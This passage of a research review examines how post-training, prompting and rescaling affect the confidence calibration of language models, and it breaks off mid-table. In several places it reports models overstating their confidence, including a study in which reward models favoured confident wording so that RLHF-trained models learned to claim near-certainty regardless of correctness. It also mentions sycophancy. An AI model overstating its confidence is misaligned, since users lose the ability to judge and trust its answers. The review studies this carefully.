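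The figures for Gemma 3 4B don't fit this description, however. With the template, its accuracy was 58.1% and its Brier score was 0.416. At that accuracy, a Brier score calculated over all four options can't exceed 0.36 if their probabilities add up to no more than 1. If the score covers only the chosen option, a model that gave every chosen answer a probability of 1 would score 0.419, very close to the reported figure. So the scores in the table above seem to cover only the chosen answer. The comparison still holds as long as the scores were calculated the same way for all three versions of each model.

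In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on 22,267 trivia questions and found that the template played a larger role. They counted confident errors, meaning wrong answers whose tokens had a geometric mean probability of at least 0.95.

| Model | Base | Tuned, plain prompt | Tuned, template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 63 | 864 | 1,630 |
| Llama-3-8B | 18 | 108 | 637 |
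| Qwen3-8B | 92 | 378 | 924 |

Removing the template eliminated 47% of the confident errors in Mistral-7B, 59% in Qwen3-8B and 83% in Llama-3-8B. By these counts, the template contributes at least as much as the weights in two of the three models, although Huang and colleagues conclude that the weights account for most of the increase in confident errors. The template may matter more here than in the ECE figures because a slight shift in probabilities near the confidence threshold can greatly change the number of errors above it.

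The paper's tables contradict each other. The base version of Llama-3.1-8B makes 38, 23 or 63 confident errors on the same questions, depending on the table. Tuning lowers that model's accuracy in one table and raises it in another. The direction of the effect on confident errors is the same throughout, but the exact sizes are unreliable.

### Short answers and step-by-step reasoning

*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* tested the theory's predictions on open-ended questions rather than multiple-choice letters, in over 650 evaluations of base and tuned models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Two of the four question sets were mathematical (GSM8K's grade-school word problems and the harder OpenMathInstruct-2), and two were factual (TriviaQA and SimpleQA).

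For each question, the researchers showed the model five examples and sampled 50 answers. They grouped the answers by meaning, using a text-matching rule for most of the mathematics and another language model for the rest. They took the share of answers in the largest group as the model's confidence, and counted the model as right if that group had the correct answer. They used the examples to prompt one of three answer styles: a word or phrase, a full sentence, or step-by-step reasoning before the answer.

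Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered in a phrase or a sentence, but many of the tuned models were miscalibrated, usually towards overconfidence. These findings extend the MMLU result to answers of several words and to a different kind of confidence.

Base models also became miscalibrated when they reasoned step by step about mathematics, but they were underconfident rather than overconfident. Tuned models that reasoned were underconfident on GSM8K and overconfident on OpenMathInstruct-2. A base model's weights are the same whether or not it reasons, so here the prompt alone was enough to make it miscalibrated.

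The underconfidence partly reflects how the study grades answers. Suppose that on every question, 60% of a model's samples are right and the rest are different wrong answers. The largest group is then right almost every time, but the confidence is only 60%, so the model looks underconfident by almost 40 points. A user who asks once gets a right answer 60% of the time, so 60% would be exactly the right confidence for that user.

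The researchers tested the theory's condition on GSM8K by training their answer-predicting add-ons for five Qwen2.5 base models in each of the three styles. The models whose add-ons predicted the distribution of answers well were also better calibrated. This supports the proposed explanation for why reasoning breaks calibration, but the evidence is a correlation on one set of questions.

### Which stage does the damage

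Comparing a released base model with the released assistant shows that post-training changed the calibration. The comparison can't show which change was responsible, because the developer changed the data, the objective and the text format between the two. Some projects also publish models from the intermediate stages, which narrows down the possible causes.

*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* compared three models from one such lineage: the base model Mistral-7B, a version with supervised fine-tuning, and a version that also had direct preference optimization (DPO), a form of preference training that learns from pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model. The supervised model stayed fairly well calibrated and the DPO model was badly miscalibrated, which is consistent with the theory.

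An earlier study, *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2023), found almost the reverse. Supervised fine-tuning harmed calibration, and RLHF did little further harm, even after three passes through the data. The researchers trained LLaMA-7B themselves, first by supervised fine-tuning on instructions and then by RLHF. They measured the ECE of the model's predicted token when it continued ordinary text, named the next entity in a Wikipedia passage, and answered MMLU questions.

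Fine-tuning harmed calibration most with Alpaca, a set of instructions and responses that a GPT model generated from 175 human-written tasks. It did less harm with OpenAssistant, a set of conversations written by volunteers, and one pass through that data even improved calibration on MMLU before later passes made it worse. Zhu and colleagues suspect that Alpaca does more harm because its examples are so alike. They found that its responses are more similar in meaning, but they didn't vary the diversity of the data separately from its source.

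The harm was also smaller with LoRA, a method that freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones. Zhu and colleagues used LoRA for the RLHF stage to save computing power, so RLHF may have looked harmless partly because LoRA limited how much it could change the model. RLHF also started from a model that was already poorly calibrated after fine-tuning on Alpaca.

Several other differences could explain why the two studies disagree:

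| | *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* | Zhu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | Mistral-7B | LLaMA-7B |
| Confidence | Share of 50 samples that agree in meaning | Probability of one predicted token |
| Preference training | DPO | Reinforcement learning with a reward model, using LoRA |
| Stage with most of the harm | Preference training | Supervised fine-tuning |

Theory suggests one way to reconcile the two studies. The argument that a model should be calibrated no longer holds once training raises its loss on new text. Several passes over a small, repetitive set of examples can raise that loss while lowering the loss on the examples themselves. Consistent with this, calibration got worse with further passes in nearly all of Zhu and colleagues' fine-tuning runs. Supervised fine-tuning might therefore preserve calibration when the data is varied and training stops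 early, and harm it otherwise, though neither study tested this directly.

Huang and colleagues provide a third set of results, from the Tülu 3 models, whose developers published every stage from Llama-3.1-8B onwards. The last stage is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. If we call an answer confident when it meets their threshold of 0.95, their counts give the following:

| Stage | Confident answers, as a share of all answers | Wrong answers, as a share of confident ones |
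|---|---|---|
| Base | 6.8% | 4.1% |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 14.4% | 8.0% |
| After DPO | 24.1% | 11.6% |
| After reinforcement learning | 28.5% | 13.5% |

Supervised fine-tuning doubled the share of confident answers that were wrong, and each later stage raised it further. The paper emphasizes that confident errors became 13.7 times as common between the first stage and the last, but much of that increase occurred because the model gave over four times as many confident answers, most of which were right.

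The threshold is also less strict than it sounds. The answers were about three tokens long, and three tokens with a probability of 0.95 each give the whole answer a probability of about 0.86, so an error rate of 13.5% among such answers could be compatible with good calibration. Still, the table shows that the same threshold became a weaker guarantee of a correct answer at every stage.

Answer length can badly distort this measure. In the Mistral-7B lineage, Huang and colleagues found 186 confident errors in the base model, 13 after supervised fine-tuning and 655 after DPO. The count fell after fine-tuning because the model had started writing full sentences, whose extra words pulled the average probability below 0.95. When they lowered the threshold to 0.80, the fine-tuned model made slightly more confident errors than the base model (1,473 against 1,341).

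Longer DPO training also worsened calibration. When Huang and colleagues trained Mistral-7B with DPO for ten passes through the data, ECE rose from 0.282 after the first pass to 0.410 after the tenth, and accuracy fell from 47.6% to 42.9%. The length of a training stage may affect calibration as much as the type of training.

### Different training from the same starting point

Training copies of one model on the same problems with different methods isolates the effect of the training objective more cleanly. *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026) compared supervised fine-tuning with GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method that scores each answer relative to other answers to the same question. GRPO improved accuracy more but left the models overconfident. Supervised fine-tuning gave much better calibration, even on questions unlike the training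 data.

According to the paper, GRPO is only partly responsible for the overconfidence, because the starting models are already overconfident once they have reasoned their way to an answer. The researchers sampled many reasoning attempts from these models and found that the token stating the final decision had a high probability in nearly every attempt. Reinforcement learning can only favor some of a model's existing attempts over others. On this account, GRPO preserved the overconfidence because it had hardly any attempts with moderate confidence to reinforce.

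GRPO can also worsen miscalibration. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) tracked Qwen3-8B during GRPO training on mathematics and tested it on problems from the 2024 AIME, a high-school competition. Average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and the variance of confidence fell from 0.006 to about 0.001. The paper's measure of calibration error rose from 0.312 to 0.362 even though accuracy improved. The formula for reward maximization predicts this pattern.

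Discrimination doesn't necessarily follow calibration. In *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, Li, Du and colleagues (2026) trained three copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which is already an assistant, on the same mathematics problems. One copy learned to imitate correct solutions from a larger model, another learned by GRPO, and the third learned by on-policy distillation, in which the model writes its own solutions and a larger model supplies the target probabilities for each token.

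They measured confidence by how concentrated the model's token probabilities were, once before it began to reason and once over the finished solution. The first measure should separate problems the model can solve from those it can't. They tested the second by checking whether a majority vote gets more accurate when it counts only the most confident tenth of the solutions. The figures are averages over four sets of mathematics problems.

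| Version | AUROC before reasoning | Accuracy of a vote among all solutions | Accuracy of a vote among the most confident tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.594 | 46.2% | 46.4% |
| Imitating solutions | 0.526 | 59.8% | 54.4% |
| GRPO | 0.320 | 57.4% | 62.8% |
| On-policy distillation | 0.644 | 58.5% | 53.5% |

Before reasoning, the GRPO model's confidence was worse than chance, tending to be higher on the problems the model failed. After reasoning, it was the only model whose confidence improved the vote by more than a fraction of a point. Reinforcement learning therefore damaged the confidence signal before reasoning but made it more useful afterward. The early signal is limited because it reflects only how sure the model is of the first token it is about to write.

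The damage also seems to be reversible. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) trained copies of Qwen3-4B-Instruct, whose last development stage had been GRPO, on identical data using supervised fine-tuning, GRPO and DPO. Supervised fine-tuning brought ECE to 0.034, with an AUROC of 0.879. Further GRPO gave an AUROC of 0.809 and improved ECE only because accuracy rose towards the model's confidence. The results for DPO were similar.

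This is good evidence that reinforcement learning doesn't permanently destroy a model's ability to be calibrated, but weaker evidence that ordinary fine-tuning would restore calibration in general. The training data covered all seven test tasks and included exercises in which the model judged its own answers, so the model had practiced something close to what the researchers measured.

### Confidence stated in words

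Most of the evidence so far concerns token probabilities or agreement among samples. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also repeated their comparison with three ways of asking about an answer. One was P(True), another was a percentage, and the last was a phrase on a seven-step scale from "very low" to "very high". They asked about each of the four MMLU options separately, whether or not the model would have chosen it. Averaging over their six models gives the following ECEs:

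| How they asked | Base | Tuned, plain prompt | Tuned, template |
|---|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 0.096 | 0.272 | 0.288 |
| Percentage | 0.393 | 0.548 | 0.608 |
| Phrase | 0.340 | 0.453 | 0.501 |

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues take these results as confirmation that post-training is the root cause of miscalibration. Post-training did make all three measures worse, but the base models were already poorly calibrated when they stated a percentage, with ECEs from 0.17 to 0.52. On average, their error was about two-thirds that of the finished assistants, so post-training can't have caused all of the miscalibration.

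Because only one option in four is right, a model that always gave 100% confidence would have an ECE of 0.75. If the models were too confident at every level, an ECE of 0.393 corresponds to an average stated confidence of about 64%. The 0.393 figure may overstate the problem in normal use, where a model gives a confidence only for the answer it chose. A base model has also had little training in following instructions, so some of its percentages may just be plausible-looking text, which would fit the imitation account.

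At least one base model, Llama 3.1 70B, had a better signal than its stated percentages. Its P(True) scores had an ECE of 0.027, compared with 0.173 for the stated percentages. Their Brier score was 0.099, while always answering 25% would give 0.1875, so the P(True) scores must have separated right options from wrong ones quite well. The base version of Gemma 3 4B had an even lower P(True) ECE, 0.021, but its Brier score of 0.188 was no better than answering 25% every time. It was calibrated because it gave almost the same score to every option, and the tuned version lost that calibration.

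### Why preference training favors confident wording

Even if stated confidence starts too high, preference training could raise it further. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) examined reward models as a possible cause of this increase. These models learn from comparisons between answers and produce the scores that RLHF maximizes.

Leng and colleagues took pairs of answers from RewardBench, a test set in which one answer in each pair is labeled as better. To each answer they added a line stating a confidence from 0 to 10, along with an instruction explaining the scale. In the key test, they compared two copies of the same answer, one with a random confidence from 7 to 10 and the other with one from 0 to 3. The reward models consistently gave a higher score to the copy with the higher confidence, whether the answer had been labeled as better or worse.

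Another test gave the better answer a low confidence rating and the worse answer a high one. The reward models then scored the worse answer higher much more often than they did without the ratings. Training on these scores encourages a model to state high confidence whether or not it is right.

Leng and colleagues compared assistants before and after RLHF on commonsense questions. After RLHF, the assistants mostly gave high confidence scores, whereas before it they had used a wider range. The researchers say that standard RLHF worsens calibration, but their results for Llama3-8B are less clear, since expected calibration error (ECE) fell in 9 of 12 comparisons across six datasets, with and without step-by-step reasoning.

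Changes in accuracy explain most of the change in ECE. On GSM8K with reasoning, RLHF raised accuracy from 55% to 74%, and ECE fell from 0.44 to 0.26. For a model that is overconfident at every level, average confidence equals accuracy plus ECE, so stated confidence was about 98.5% before RLHF and 99.6% after it. By the same calculation, confidence rose in all 12 comparisons, but by at most about 2 points, because it was already between 86% and 99% after supervised fine-tuning and had little room to rise.

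The standard training prompts never included a request for a confidence level, so the reward model had no stated confidence to score. Leng and colleagues also ran the training with such a request in a quarter of the single-turn prompts, using the same biased reward model. Stated confidence, by the same calculation, then rose to between 96% and 100% on every dataset, with or without reasoning. When the model answered directly, its AUROC was between 0.50 and 0.52 on all six datasets, so its confidence had become almost useless for telling right answers from wrong ones. Mistral-7B changed much less with the same training.

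This experiment is the most direct evidence that preference training can make a model overstate its confidence. But the large effect appeared only when the model stated its confidence during training and the reward model scored what it said. Developers don't usually publish how often their training prompts ask for a confidence, so it's hard to know how much of the overconfidence in commercial assistants comes from this kind of training.

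## Changing the prompt or rescaling the score with the weights fixed

Outsiders can't retrain a commercial assistant, but they can change how they ask for its confidence and adjust the number it gives. If a new prompt removes most of the error, that is good evidence that prompting can fix miscalibration, whatever training did to the model. Adjusting the number is a useful comparison because it shows how much of the error can be removed without getting new information from the model.

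### Asking for several guesses

*Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known evidence for prompting. It tested five assistants, all now several generations old: GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 1, Claude 2 and Llama-2-70B-Chat. The questions came from TriviaQA, TruthfulQA and SciQ, which contains science exam questions. The models answered in their own words, and a GPT model judged whether each answer matched the reference answer.

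The researchers compared stated confidence with what they call the model's conditional probability. Token probabilities weren't available for many of these assistants, so the researchers used confidence estimated from ten sampled answers instead, though later papers often cite the result as one about token probabilities.

They also varied the number of guesses. One prompt asked for a single best guess and the probability that it was right. Others asked for two or four guesses with a probability for each, and the researchers kept the guess with the highest probability. The idea comes from psychology, where people become less overconfident if they consider other answers first. Averaging over the five models gives these ECEs:

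| Question set | Sampling confidence | Stated, one guess | Stated, two guesses | Stated, four guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.106 | 0.057 | 0.046 | 0.062 |
| SciQ | 0.228 | 0.220 | 0.153 | 0.085 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.428 | 0.382 | 0.365 | 0.256 |

With one guess, stated confidence had a lower ECE than sampling in 12 of the 15 combinations of model and question set, though the average difference on SciQ was tiny. With four guesses, it was lower in 14. GPT-4's ECE on SciQ was 0.219 from sampling, 0.201 with one guess and 0.056 with four. Asking GPT-3.5 to reason step by step did not consistently help.

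So the same weights can give an ECE of 0.22 or 0.085 on the same questions, depending on how many guesses the prompt asks for, as the prompting view predicts. Results on TruthfulQA also support that view. A model that has learned a common misconception tends to repeat it, so its samples agree and its sampling confidence is high. But GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 stated lower confidence on TruthfulQA than on the other two sets, which suggests that their stated confidence carried information that agreement among samples did not.

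### Level and discrimination

The drop in ECE with more guesses could come from lower confidence on all answers or from better discrimination between right and wrong ones. The second would be much more useful to someone deciding which answers to check.

Suppose a model answers 40 hard questions and 40 easy ones, giving half its answers in each set 90% confidence and the other half 70%. On the hard questions, 13 of the 20 answers at 90% are right, and 9 of the 20 at 70%. On the easy questions, 18 and 14 are right, so the model is perfectly calibrated there. We then add an instruction to be modest, and the model lowers every confidence by 20 points.

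| | ECE | AUROC | Brier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard questions, original prompt | 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.300 |
| Hard questions, every confidence 20 points lower | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.240 |
| Easy questions, original prompt | 0 | 0.66 | 0.150 |
| Easy questions, every confidence 20 points lower | 0.20 | 0.66 | 0.190 |

On the hard questions, the new prompt removes four-fifths of the calibration error. On the easy ones, it creates an error of 20 points, this time from underconfidence. AUROC doesn't change on either set. On a benchmark that mixed the two sets, ECE would improve from 0.125 to 0.075, which would hide the damage to the easy half.

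Suppose a different prompt gets the model to reconsider its answers to the hard questions. The model lowers its confidence from 90% to 70% on five of the seven wrong answers it had been most sure of, and changes nothing else. AUROC rises from 0.60 to 0.74, but ECE only falls from 0.25 to 0.225. This prompt is better than the instruction to be modest, even though it looks nearly useless by ECE, because anyone with some marked answers can correct the confidence levels afterwards. If each confidence were replaced with the measured accuracy at that level, the Brier score would be 0.187 after this prompt and 0.238 after the instruction to be modest.

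In the preregistered study *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Moore (2026) found that current models are overconfident on average, most of all on difficult tests, but substantially underconfident on easy ones. A prompt that calls for more modesty on all tests would therefore push confidence in the wrong direction on the easy ones.

### Rescaling the score

Temperature scaling turns a confidence *c* into log odds, divides by a temperature *T*, and converts the result back:

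$$\ln\frac{\hat c}{1-\hat c} = \frac{1}{T}\,\ln\frac{c}{1-c}.$$

With *T* = 2.5, a confidence of 95% becomes 76% and one of 60% becomes 54%. A confidence of 50% stays where it is.

Adjusting a single temperature can correct much of the miscalibration in the probabilities a model assigns to its answers. In 2022, Anthropic's *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* reported that a temperature of 2.5 largely fixed the calibration of a model trained with RLHF, and that the same value worked across the paper's tests.

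The formula for reward maximization suggests why one number might be enough. If a calibrated starting model gives one of two possible answers a probability of *p*, training on a correctness reward with penalty strength β changes the log odds of that answer to

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} + \frac{2p-1}{\beta}.$$

When *p* is not too far from one half, 2*p* − 1 is about half of the log odds, so the expression is roughly the original log odds multiplied by 1 + 1/(2β). Dividing by that factor roughly undoes the change. If β is one third, the factor is 2.5. Training then gives an answer with an 80% chance of being right a probability of 96%, and dividing the log odds by 2.5 brings it back to 78%. The RLHF model of 2022 learned from people's preferences, not from a correctness reward, so this only illustrates how training could inflate all the probabilities in a regular way that is easy to reverse.

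Stated confidence doesn't seem to be off by any such regular amount. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* fitted temperatures to the percentages stated by eleven open models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. For Qwen2.5-7B, the fitted temperature was 0.97 on ARC and 8.94 on TruthfulQA. The two differ so much because the model's stated confidence hardly varies, while its accuracy is 88% on ARC and 69% on TruthfulQA. Applying the TruthfulQA temperature on ARC would turn a stated 90% into 56% and make the model underconfident by about 30 points.

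The same study asked how specific a correction has to be. It took the 14 combinations of model and test for which a temperature could work at all, and measured the ECE that remained after fitting on separate questions:

| Temperature fitted | Mean ECE on new questions |
|---|---|
| One for everything | 0.157 |
| One for each test | 0.155 |
| One for each model on each test | 0.072 |

A correction therefore needs graded answers from the same model on the same kind of question. A developer who runs one model on one task may well have these, but someone who asks a chat assistant about all sorts of topics does not.

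In the other eight combinations, no temperature could have worked. Temperature scaling divides the log odds by a positive number, which never changes their sign, so a confidence above 50% stays above 50%. If a model always states more than 50% and is right less than half the time, some overconfidence will remain at any temperature. Qwen2.5-0.5B was right on 22.4% of the TruthfulQA questions, so its ECE could not fall below 0.276, and the best temperature got it to 0.283.

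Platt scaling avoids this limit by also adding a constant to the log odds. On ARC, where Gemma3-1B got 25.5% of the questions right, temperature scaling reduced its ECE from 0.687 to 0.262, and Platt scaling reduced it to 0.030. The model was then very well calibrated, but its AUROC was 0.516, barely better than chance. A reader can learn little more from the corrected scores than that the model is right about a quarter of the time.

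No correction of this kind could have done better. The paper proves that if a correction is strictly increasing, then for any threshold on the corrected scores there is a threshold on the original ones that picks out exactly the same answers. AUROC, and the trade-off between how many answers one accepts and how many of those are wrong, are therefore the same before and after. (Isotonic regression can make matters slightly worse, because it merges neighboring scores. In this study it reduced an average of about 20 distinct confidence levels to about 5.)

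The scores are hard to act on in practice. The paper used 200 marked questions per test to look for a confidence threshold above which it could guarantee an error rate of at most 20%, with 95% statistical confidence. It found one for only 3 of the 22 combinations of model and test, and for none when it lowered the limit to 10%. The stricter guarantee is hard to get with so few marked questions, but the weak ordering of the scores also contributes.

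Tian and colleagues also fitted a temperature for each method and reported the Brier score after rescaling. Averaged over all 15 combinations, it was 0.201 with one guess and 0.198 with four. The large advantage in ECE from asking for four guesses almost disappears after this rescaling, so the extra guesses seem to have mainly lowered the overall level of confidence.

The advantage over sampling holds up better after temperature scaling, but only on TruthfulQA, where the average Brier score was 0.369 for sampling confidence and 0.247 for stated confidence with one guess. On the other two sets, sampling did slightly better (0.171 against 0.178). These comparisons are imperfect because the methods can select different answers and so differ in accuracy, and because a temperature can't fully correct a model that is usually wrong. Still, they suggest that questions with tempting wrong answers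 are where asking a model for its confidence gave the researchers information that resampling did not.

In their test of verbal phrases, Tian and colleagues also rescaled the models' confidence. The models chose from phrases such as "almost certain" and "likely", which the researchers converted into numbers using a survey of what the phrases meant to 123 people. They then replaced each phrase's surveyed meaning with the model's measured accuracy when it used that phrase. This reduced GPT-4's ECE from 0.241 to 0.082 on TruthfulQA questions not used in the fitting. GPT-4 had used the phrases consistently enough to be informative, but not with the meanings people gave them.

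### Showing the model wrong answers

*Mind the Confidence Gap* (Chhikara, 2025) gave models the alternatives that the four-guess prompt asks them to think of. It tested nine models on factual questions from three datasets, first as open questions and then with a list of options containing the right answer and several distractors (plausible wrong answers). Adding the options reduced ECE by as much as 90%. The smaller models improved the most but remained badly calibrated, and questions about people stayed difficult throughout.

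Larger models did not always benefit from the options. Chhikara reports that GPT-4o and GPT-4-turbo were worse calibrated with the options than without them on TriviaQA, which is easy for these models. The prompt may have lowered confidence that was already about right, as in the worked example, but a higher ECE alone doesn't show whether a model has become underconfident or overconfident.

The gains are also hard to interpret, because the options made the questions easier. Accuracy rose by as much as a relative 460%, and ECE falls whenever accuracy climbs towards a fixed confidence. If a model states 90% confidence in every answer, a 460% rise in accuracy from 15% to 84% would cut ECE from 0.75 to 0.06, or by 92%. Gains as large as Chhikara's could therefore arise even if the distractors didn't lower the model's confidence. A person who needs the answer to a question also can't use this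 prompt, since they would have to know the right answer to include it among the options.

*CaliDist* (2026) is designed to use distractors without making the question easier. It adds distracting material to the prompt, measures how much the model's prediction and uncertainty change, and lowers the original confidence more when they change a lot. Across six models and seven text-classification tests, it lowered the average ECE from 23% to 7%. Because the correction varies by question, the method can change the order of the scores, which temperature scaling can't do. It could therefore improve discrimination, although a lower ECE doesn't show that it has. It also takes extra queries for every question.

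### Presenting the answer as the user's

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found a simpler remedy, which changes only who appears to have given the answer. They put the answer either in the assistant's message, as in normal use, or in the user's message, and then asked the model how confident it was in the answer. They used the same six tuned models and the same MMLU questions as in their comparison with base models.

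Moving the answer to the user's message lowered ECE on average with all three ways of asking:

| How they asked | ECE, answer shown as the model's | ECE, answer shown as the user's | Reduction | Share of the error left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 0.288 | 0.190 | 0.098 | 66% |
| Percentage | 0.608 | 0.429 | 0.179 | 71% |
| Phrase | 0.501 | 0.240 | 0.261 | 48% |

This is a large effect for a change that requires no training, and with phrases it left the tuned models better calibrated than their base versions. But at least half of the error remained, and sometimes two-thirds or more. The models' confidences in a question's four options should add up to 100%. They totaled 198% to 315%, depending on how the researchers asked, when the answers appeared to be the model's own, and still totaled 135% to 243% when the answers appeared to be the user's.

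Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues call the effect an ownership bias. Sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with the user, would have had the opposite effect, making them more confident in the user's answers. The researchers explain the bias by saying that the model treats having given an answer as a sign that it must have been confident in it.

The two prompts differ in wording as well as in who gives the answer, and some of the effect may come from the wording. One asks about "your answer" and the other about "the answer", and they introduce the question with different sentences. Some of the assistant's "own" answers were also ones it would not have given, because the researchers wrote each of the four options into its message in turn.

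Most of the improvement in the calibration of stated confidence seems to come from lower average confidence. Average confidence fell by 0.181 with percentages and by 0.268 with phrases, and ECE fell by almost exactly the same amounts. But lower confidence didn't always improve calibration. With P(True), the average confidence of Qwen3 4B fell by 0.164, while its ECE improved by only 0.002.

The Brier scores lead to a similar conclusion. With the answer in the user's message, the models averaged 0.208 with P(True), 0.352 with percentages and 0.181 with phrases. Always answering 25% would score 0.1875, so a reader would still have done much better to assume 25% every time than to use the models' percentages.

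Some results, though, suggest more than a uniform reduction in confidence. The paper reports a group of wrong answers that received a confidence close to zero when presented as the user's and up to 60% when presented as the model's own. With phrases, the two Qwen3 models reached Brier scores of about 0.06, which is possible only if their confidence separated right options from wrong ones well. These two results are the study's best support for the prompting view. It is unclear whether the separation existed before the prompt changed, because the paper doesn't report AUROC and, when it pools all the models, finds no clear difference between the confidence in right and wrong answers.

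The prompt also reduced ECE on GSM8K, TruthfulQA and a version of MMLU without options, with average reductions between 0.063 and 0.181. The effect isn't limited to small open models, since the ECE of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on MMLU fell by 0.077 with P(True), 0.087 with percentages and 0.113 with phrases. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues describe their prompt as a mitigation that doesn't remove the causes of overconfidence.

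Tian and colleagues scored only the answer a model had chosen, while Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues scored the model's confidence in all four options, including the ones it would have rejected. This difference may explain why their results seem to contradict each other. For GPT-3.5, Tian and colleagues found that a stated probability was better calibrated than P(True) on all three question sets. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that percentages were far worse calibrated than P(True), with an ECE of 0.608 against 0.288.

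The same model can do well when scored only on its choices and badly when scored on every option. Suppose it picks the right one of four options 80% of the time and states 90% confidence in its choice. Its ECE on those choices is 0.10. If someone presents each of the other three options as its answer and it states 60% confidence in each, each is right less than 7% of the time on average, so the gap is about 0.53. Averaged over all four options, the ECE is 0.425. High confidence in rejected options is a fault that matters when a model reviews answers from elsewhere, but it doesn't show how well the model is calibrated on the answers it gives.

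The studies also used different models and different kinds of question, so the scoring may not explain the whole difference. Comparing stated confidence with answer probabilities within the newer study can't settle how much the scoring explains, because that study's ECEs for the letters A to D appear to cover only the chosen answer.

### Equivalent wordings

Prompting can fix miscalibration only if good prompts also work beyond the tests used to choose them. The paper usually cited for the opposing view of prompting is *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (Xiong and colleagues, 2024). *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (Meyer, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) cites it among broad evaluations that found persistent overconfidence, large effects of the prompt, and no single best way of asking across all settings. According to Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues,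 the 2024 paper also raised the possibility that models are imitating how people express uncertainty.

Tian and colleagues had found the same sensitivity. When they asked GPT-3.5 for an answer and its probability in a single reply, the model's ECE was 0.068 on TriviaQA and 0.234 on SciQ. When they asked for the answer first and the probability in a second message, ECE rose to 0.131 on TriviaQA and 0.340 on SciQ.

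Meyer and colleagues tested whether the wording of a confidence question matters when the answer stays fixed. They gave DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 the same 100 TriviaQA questions, dropped one whose reference answer was disputable, and asked about each remaining answer in three ways. The original wording asked for the probability that the answer was true. A paraphrase asked for the probability that it was correct on a scale from 0 to 100, and a reversed version asked for the probability that it was incorrect.

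Rewording the question changed the score by an average of 0.043 to 0.084, depending on the version, and moved between 4 and 9 of the 99 answers across a threshold of 0.8. Someone who checks only the answers scoring below 0.8 would therefore check a slightly different set with each wording.

The study can't show which wording is best because the models gave too few wrong answers, 9 for DeepSeek and 8 for Sonnet. Each of Sonnet's errors can therefore change its AUROC by up to 0.125. The largest change Meyer and colleagues observed was a fall from 0.959 to 0.909 for Sonnet with the reversed question. A single wrong answer could cause that by moving up the ranking past 40% of the right ones. The researchers themselves say their samples are too small for firm comparisons.

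Their simplest prompt worked well for both models. When the model stated its confidence together with its answer, ECE was 0.029 for DeepSeek and 0.048 for Sonnet, and AUROC was above 0.93 for both. DeepSeek's ECE rose to 0.133 when a second message asked for the probability that the same answer was true. This time the model was underconfident. Its scores averaged 78%, but 91% of its answers were right. These numbers are also rough because there were so few wrong answers, but they show that a poorly chosen prompt can make a model look underconfident as well as overconfident.

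Grading can affect measured calibration as much as the prompt's wording does. The automatic comparison with the reference answers marked four of DeepSeek's right answers and three of Sonnet's as wrong, for instance when the answer and the reference differed only as "Hazell" and "James Hazell" do. A confident right answer marked wrong looks like overconfidence, and a researcher who tried to fix it with a better prompt would be correcting an error the model hadn't made.

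*Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* also tested a second prompt wording on TruthfulQA with three of its open models. Median stated confidence stayed between 90% and 95%, although accuracy ranged from 27% to 78%, and AUROC stayed between 0.54 and 0.58. The paper concludes that overconfidence is a property of the models, not of one prompt. Two wordings on one test can't establish that for prompts in general, and neither was designed to reduce confidence. The result is compatible with Meyer and colleagues' findings, since individual scores can move several points in both directions while the average hardly changes.

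### Praise for caution

Researchers can also use a prompt to try to change a model's goal. In *Do LLMs Know They're Being Tested?*, Ahmed, Zaman and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, short mathematics problems with prompts that praised either expressing doubt when unsure or answering confidently and concisely. They ran each version 24 times at medium and high reasoning settings.

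When the prompt praised caution, the model hedged in 3 or 4 of the 24 runs at each setting, compared with 1 when the prompt praised confidence. Accuracy was the same with both prompts at the medium setting, but at the high setting the model gave 19 right answers with the cautious prompt and 16 with the confident one. It gave 4 wrong answers without hedging with the cautious prompt and 8 with the confident one.

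The direction is plausible, but the counts are very small. If each of those 12 errors had been equally likely to occur under either prompt, a split at least as uneven as 8 to 4 would happen about 39% of the time. Ahmed and colleagues looked for hedging in the text and didn't ask the model for a number, so the experiment doesn't measure ECE. Their prompts praised an attitude but didn't set a confidence threshold for answering, so fewer confident errors could simply reflect a greater readiness to hedge. Judging whether the model hedged on the right problems would require knowing how often it also hedged when its answer was correct.

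## What the model's internal states show about its confidence

Prompting can fix miscalibration only if the model has a better estimate of its own accuracy than the one it states. Researchers look for this estimate in the model's hidden states, the lists of numbers it computes for each token at each layer.

### Predicting correctness with a probe

The usual tool is a linear probe. Researchers give the model questions with known answers, save a hidden state *h* for each one, and mark whether the model's answer was right. They then look for weights *w* and a constant *b* that bring

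$$\hat p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h+b)}}$$

as close as possible to the marks. The model itself doesn't change. If the probe separates right answers from wrong ones better than the stated confidence does on new questions, the hidden states contain information that the stated number leaves out.

Kale (2026), in *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*, ran this comparison on five open models with about 8 to 32 billion parameters. Each model stated its confidence before answering and again afterwards, and Kale trained probes on the hidden states at both points. The table shows how the best probes compared with the stated confidence:

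| Questions | AUROC, before answering | AUROC, after answering | ECE, before answering | ECE, after answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
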